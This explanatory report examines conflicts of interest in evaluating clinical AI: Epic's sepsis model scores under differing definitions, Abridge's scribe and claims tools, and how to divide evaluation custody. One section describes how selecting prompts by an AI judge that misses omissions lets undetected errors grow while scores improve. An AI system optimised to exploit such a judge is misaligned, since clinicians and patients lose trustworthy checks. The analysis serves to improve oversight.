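Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The dispute was about definitions, and the outside researchers did not accuse Epic of misreporting its results.

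Two of Epic's choices explain much of the gap, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored warnings that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but its definition wasn't clinically meaningful.

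Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Even so, at Michigan the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time outside researchers broadly confirmed its figures. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found scores of 0.82 to 0.92 in 2026. They got Epic's numbers from a video meeting with two people from Epic, which other researchers can't consult.

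Two further studies of the second version show how much the evaluator's choices still matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham and varied the definition of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a single definition for 31,951 stays at another Boston-area system and compared counting by patient with counting by prediction.

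| Study | What counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as defined for public health surveillance | 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as most researchers define it | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Sepsis as defined for Medicare's quality measure | 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One result per hospital stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One result per hour of the stay | 0.62 |
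| Tuttle and colleagues | One per hour, muting alerts for eight hours after each one | 0.53 |

The per-stay method takes a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. The hourly method checks every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. At the threshold Epic suggested for initial testing, the per-stay method gives about 6 false alerts for every true one, and the hourly method gives 24. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on the length of the window, and Tuttle and colleagues think neither method is right for every purpose. Depending on the method, a vendor could honestly report 0.86 and a critic 0.53.

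These studies show that definitions can change a result enormously, but not that Epic chose its definitions to make the model look better. The remaining risk comes from Epic supplying the record system, the model and the model's design. Dutta and colleagues note that only customers can get the full details of the model's development.

### Abridge: drafting the note and checking the claim

Abridge's scribe drafts the note, and the company's other products act on its contents. Abridge's *Now in Practice* (2026) describes a feature that detects missing or vague diagnoses during a hospital stay and queries the doctor about them inside the note. Its *Revenue Intelligence* says the software also suggests diagnosis and risk-adjustment codes and "protects revenue". The claims tool from September 2026 then compares the final codes with the conversation and the rest of the record.

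Checking a claim against the original conversation could catch a diagnosis that the scribe invented, but not if the checker makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims contain an unsupported diagnosis, and 60 of those began when the scribe misheard the patient. A separate reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses 20. Checking software that mishears the same 60 conversations, but catches 80% of the other errors, finds only 32 and misses 68.

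Pennic reports that the tool doesn't change codes or claims itself, and that hospital staff decide what to do about each discrepancy. The tool also flags whether a condition was present on arrival, which Pennic says protects hospitals from improper penalties and preserves their published quality scores. The tool can therefore affect a hospital's quality scores as well as its bills.

Nothing published shows that Abridge's review tool favors higher payments or overlooks the scribe's errors. A hospital could test this by taking 200 audited claims, adding an unsupported diagnosis to 50 and removing a supported one from another 50. A fair tool should flag both kinds of error about equally often and flag few of the other 100 claims.

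The company's investors add another possible conflict. Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Seeks to Connect Care Delivery, Payment, Research* reports that the drug maker Eli Lilly invested in Abridge in June 2026. Abridge also advises doctors during visits and plans to suggest when a patient might suit a clinical trial. The arrangement resembles Practice Fusion's only in structure, because there is no evidence that Lilly has influenced any suggestion. A hospital could still ask for the rules behind each suggestion and the names of everyone who helped write those rules.

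Abridge says that AHIMA, the coding association that helped write the query guidelines, will help evaluate Abridge's coding. This could be a useful check, but the announcement doesn't specify who will choose the records or whether AHIMA may publish a poor result.

Like Abridge, Oracle is combining these roles. *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026) describes the additions by Oracle, which also sells the underlying record system.

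### When an AI judge chooses the tool

Vendors can't pay clinicians to read millions of notes, so some use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) argues that a judge stops being only a measuring instrument once a team uses its scores to pick a prompt or train a model. The team will then tend to keep errors the judge doesn't detect.

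An AI scribe might leave out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. AI judges are bad at noticing this kind of error. In one experiment, eight judge designs were only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they detected added or altered facts well. Omissions were also the most common error in the University of California, Davis, scribe pilot.

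Suppose a vendor compares two prompts for its scribe using a judge that catches 90% of invented statements and 10% of omissions. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that no note has both kinds of error and the judge produces no false positives.

| Per 1,000 notes | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invented statement | 100 | 20 |
| Notes with an omission | 50 | 200 |
| All notes with an error | 150 | 220 |
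| Notes the judge flags | 95 | 38 |

The vendor chooses prompt B because the judge flags fewer than half as many notes under B, although B makes more errors. If the vendor repeats this with every update, omissions may keep rising while the results on the dashboard improve.

Agreement with clinicians is a poor safeguard against this. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it still agrees with clinicians 95% of the time. Changing the judge's instructions can also change the result. In an audit of three commercial scribes, a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

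Abou Mrad and colleagues propose an independent clinical test for changes that a judge has driven:

1. Compare the new version directly with the one it would replace.
2. Use sealed cases that nobody used during development.
3. Have assessors who did not build the judge or choose the new version rate the results, without knowing which version produced them or how the judge scored them.
4. Set the criteria for acceptance in advance, and assess harms and failures in particular groups of patients separately.

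They also want a trial in normal clinical use for broad, high-risk changes that would be hard to reverse. If a team keeps revising its prompt after seeing results on the sealed cases, those cases are no longer independent.

The basic test is feasible for an AI scribe. Detecting the difference between error rates of 15% and 22% would take about 480 notes from each version. At ten minutes a note, clinicians would need about 160 hours to review them all, and they would need the recordings or full transcripts to notice omissions.

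The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that 19 of their 66 references are preprints and that nobody has tested whether their requirements are practical. Two studies they cite found that training a model on a judge's scores made some answers worse, but neither measured harm to patients. One of the researchers also co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for clinical AI.

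### The best-informed evaluator

Lin and colleagues explain that keeping vendors out of evaluation can backfire, because the company that runs an AI system often has the most complete records of when people used it, under what conditions and how it failed. Their example is Waymo, the driverless car company, whose mileage data let its researchers calculate crash rates that nobody could get from public crash reports. Similarly, a scribe vendor knows which visits used the scribe and which version was running.

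They recommend keeping the operator involved and reducing the risk through transparency, independent replication, outside audits and controlled access to data. Their argument is conceptual and draws on driverless cars, but the sepsis studies partly test it in medicine.

Disclosure helped least. A reader who knows how Epic defined sepsis can suspect that 0.76 to 0.83 is too high, but someone had to rerun the model on patient data to get 0.63.

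Replication worked, but slowly. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022, and outside studies by Wong's teams appeared about three years after each release. Replication fails if the second team uses the same flawed data. Repeating Epic's original analysis with the same billing codes and onset times might have confirmed the original score.

Controlled access looks the most promising. In the 2026 study, each health system analyzed its own patients and the researchers pooled only the results, so no patient data moved between systems. But whoever prepares the data can still decide which patients to include, so outsiders need access to the original records for at least a sample of patients.

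### Hospitals and insurers have interests too

A hospital has better access than an outsider and doesn't profit from selling the tool. But it may earn more when the tool adds diagnoses, and the executives who bought the tool may not want to publish a bad result. Customers can also have financial ties to the vendor. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes a settlement with eClinicalWorks that resolved allegations that it paid kickbacks to certain customers.

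Insurers gain when they refuse or reduce a claim, which is a reason to be cautious about their coding studies. An insurer that judges a claims-review tool by the money it saves will count every wrongly refused claim as a success. Independent clinicians should therefore read a random sample of refusals as well as the ones that hospitals appeal.

The two roles can also overlap. Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Sharpens Focus on Real-Time Prior Authorization* reports that the insurer Highmark Health uses Abridge in its own hospital network and has worked with the company on software for prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. The software applies Highmark's rules during the visit and points out questions the doctor hasn't asked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior auth plot twist*. This may get patients treated sooner. But a higher approval rate would be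 weak evidence of better care, because Highmark sets the rules, helps build the tool and decides which requests to approve.

The vendor, the hospital and the insurer can each publish a figure that is true but partial. Suppose a tool adds 1,000 diagnoses, doctors accept all of them, and 600 are correct. The vendor can report that doctors accepted all 1,000, the hospital can report that the tool found 600 missed conditions, and the insurer can report that 400 codes had no support.

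An auditor paid according to the result still has a financial interest, but a different one. *Brellium Raises $23M and Launches CortexLM with a Financial Guarantee* (Pennic, 2026) describes a company that audits charts and guarantees providers against insurers taking money back. The guarantee gives the company a good reason to catch unsupported codes that insurers would find, but a weaker reason to look for missing diagnoses or for errors that insurers ignore.

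### Dividing custody

Every party has either an interest in the result or limited access, so none of them should control the whole evaluation alone. A workable division might be as follows.

| Part of the evaluation | Who controls it | How others check it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | Clinicians, patients and an outside evaluator | They publish it before the tool goes live |
| Data extraction | The hospital's data staff | The evaluator compares a random sample with the original records |
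| Tool versions and usage records | The vendor supplies them as events happen | The hospital keeps its own copy |
| Analysis code | The outside evaluator | Anyone can read it, and the vendor can rerun it |
| Publication | The outside evaluator | A public register lists every evaluation at the start |

The data staff shouldn't report to the executive who bought the tool or to the billing department. Their work also needs to be checked on more records than is usual. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their data queries by reviewing 35 random records. Even if all 35 were correct, as many as 8% of the remaining records could be wrong. If 300 records were reviewed and all were correct, that limit would fall to about 1%.

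The evaluator should write the analysis code using invented data and finalize it before receiving the real results. If the vendor later objects to a definition, the vendor can change that definition in the code, rerun it under the hospital's supervision and publish both sets of results. The hospital pays a fixed fee in advance, so the evaluator earns the same whatever the result.

Publication rights have to be in the purchase contract, because a vendor has little reason to grant them after the sale. The contract could give the vendor 30 days to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, without letting the vendor, the hospital or an insurer that helps pay block publication. With a public register of evaluations, readers of the three flattering case studies would know that 17 other hospitals had also evaluated the scribe. They could then ask for the average result across all 20, which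 would be close to zero.

Some vendors will refuse these terms, and a small clinic can't easily insist on them or hire its own evaluator. Clinics could negotiate as a group and share one evaluator. Each clinic would run the same code on its own patient records and send back only the totals.
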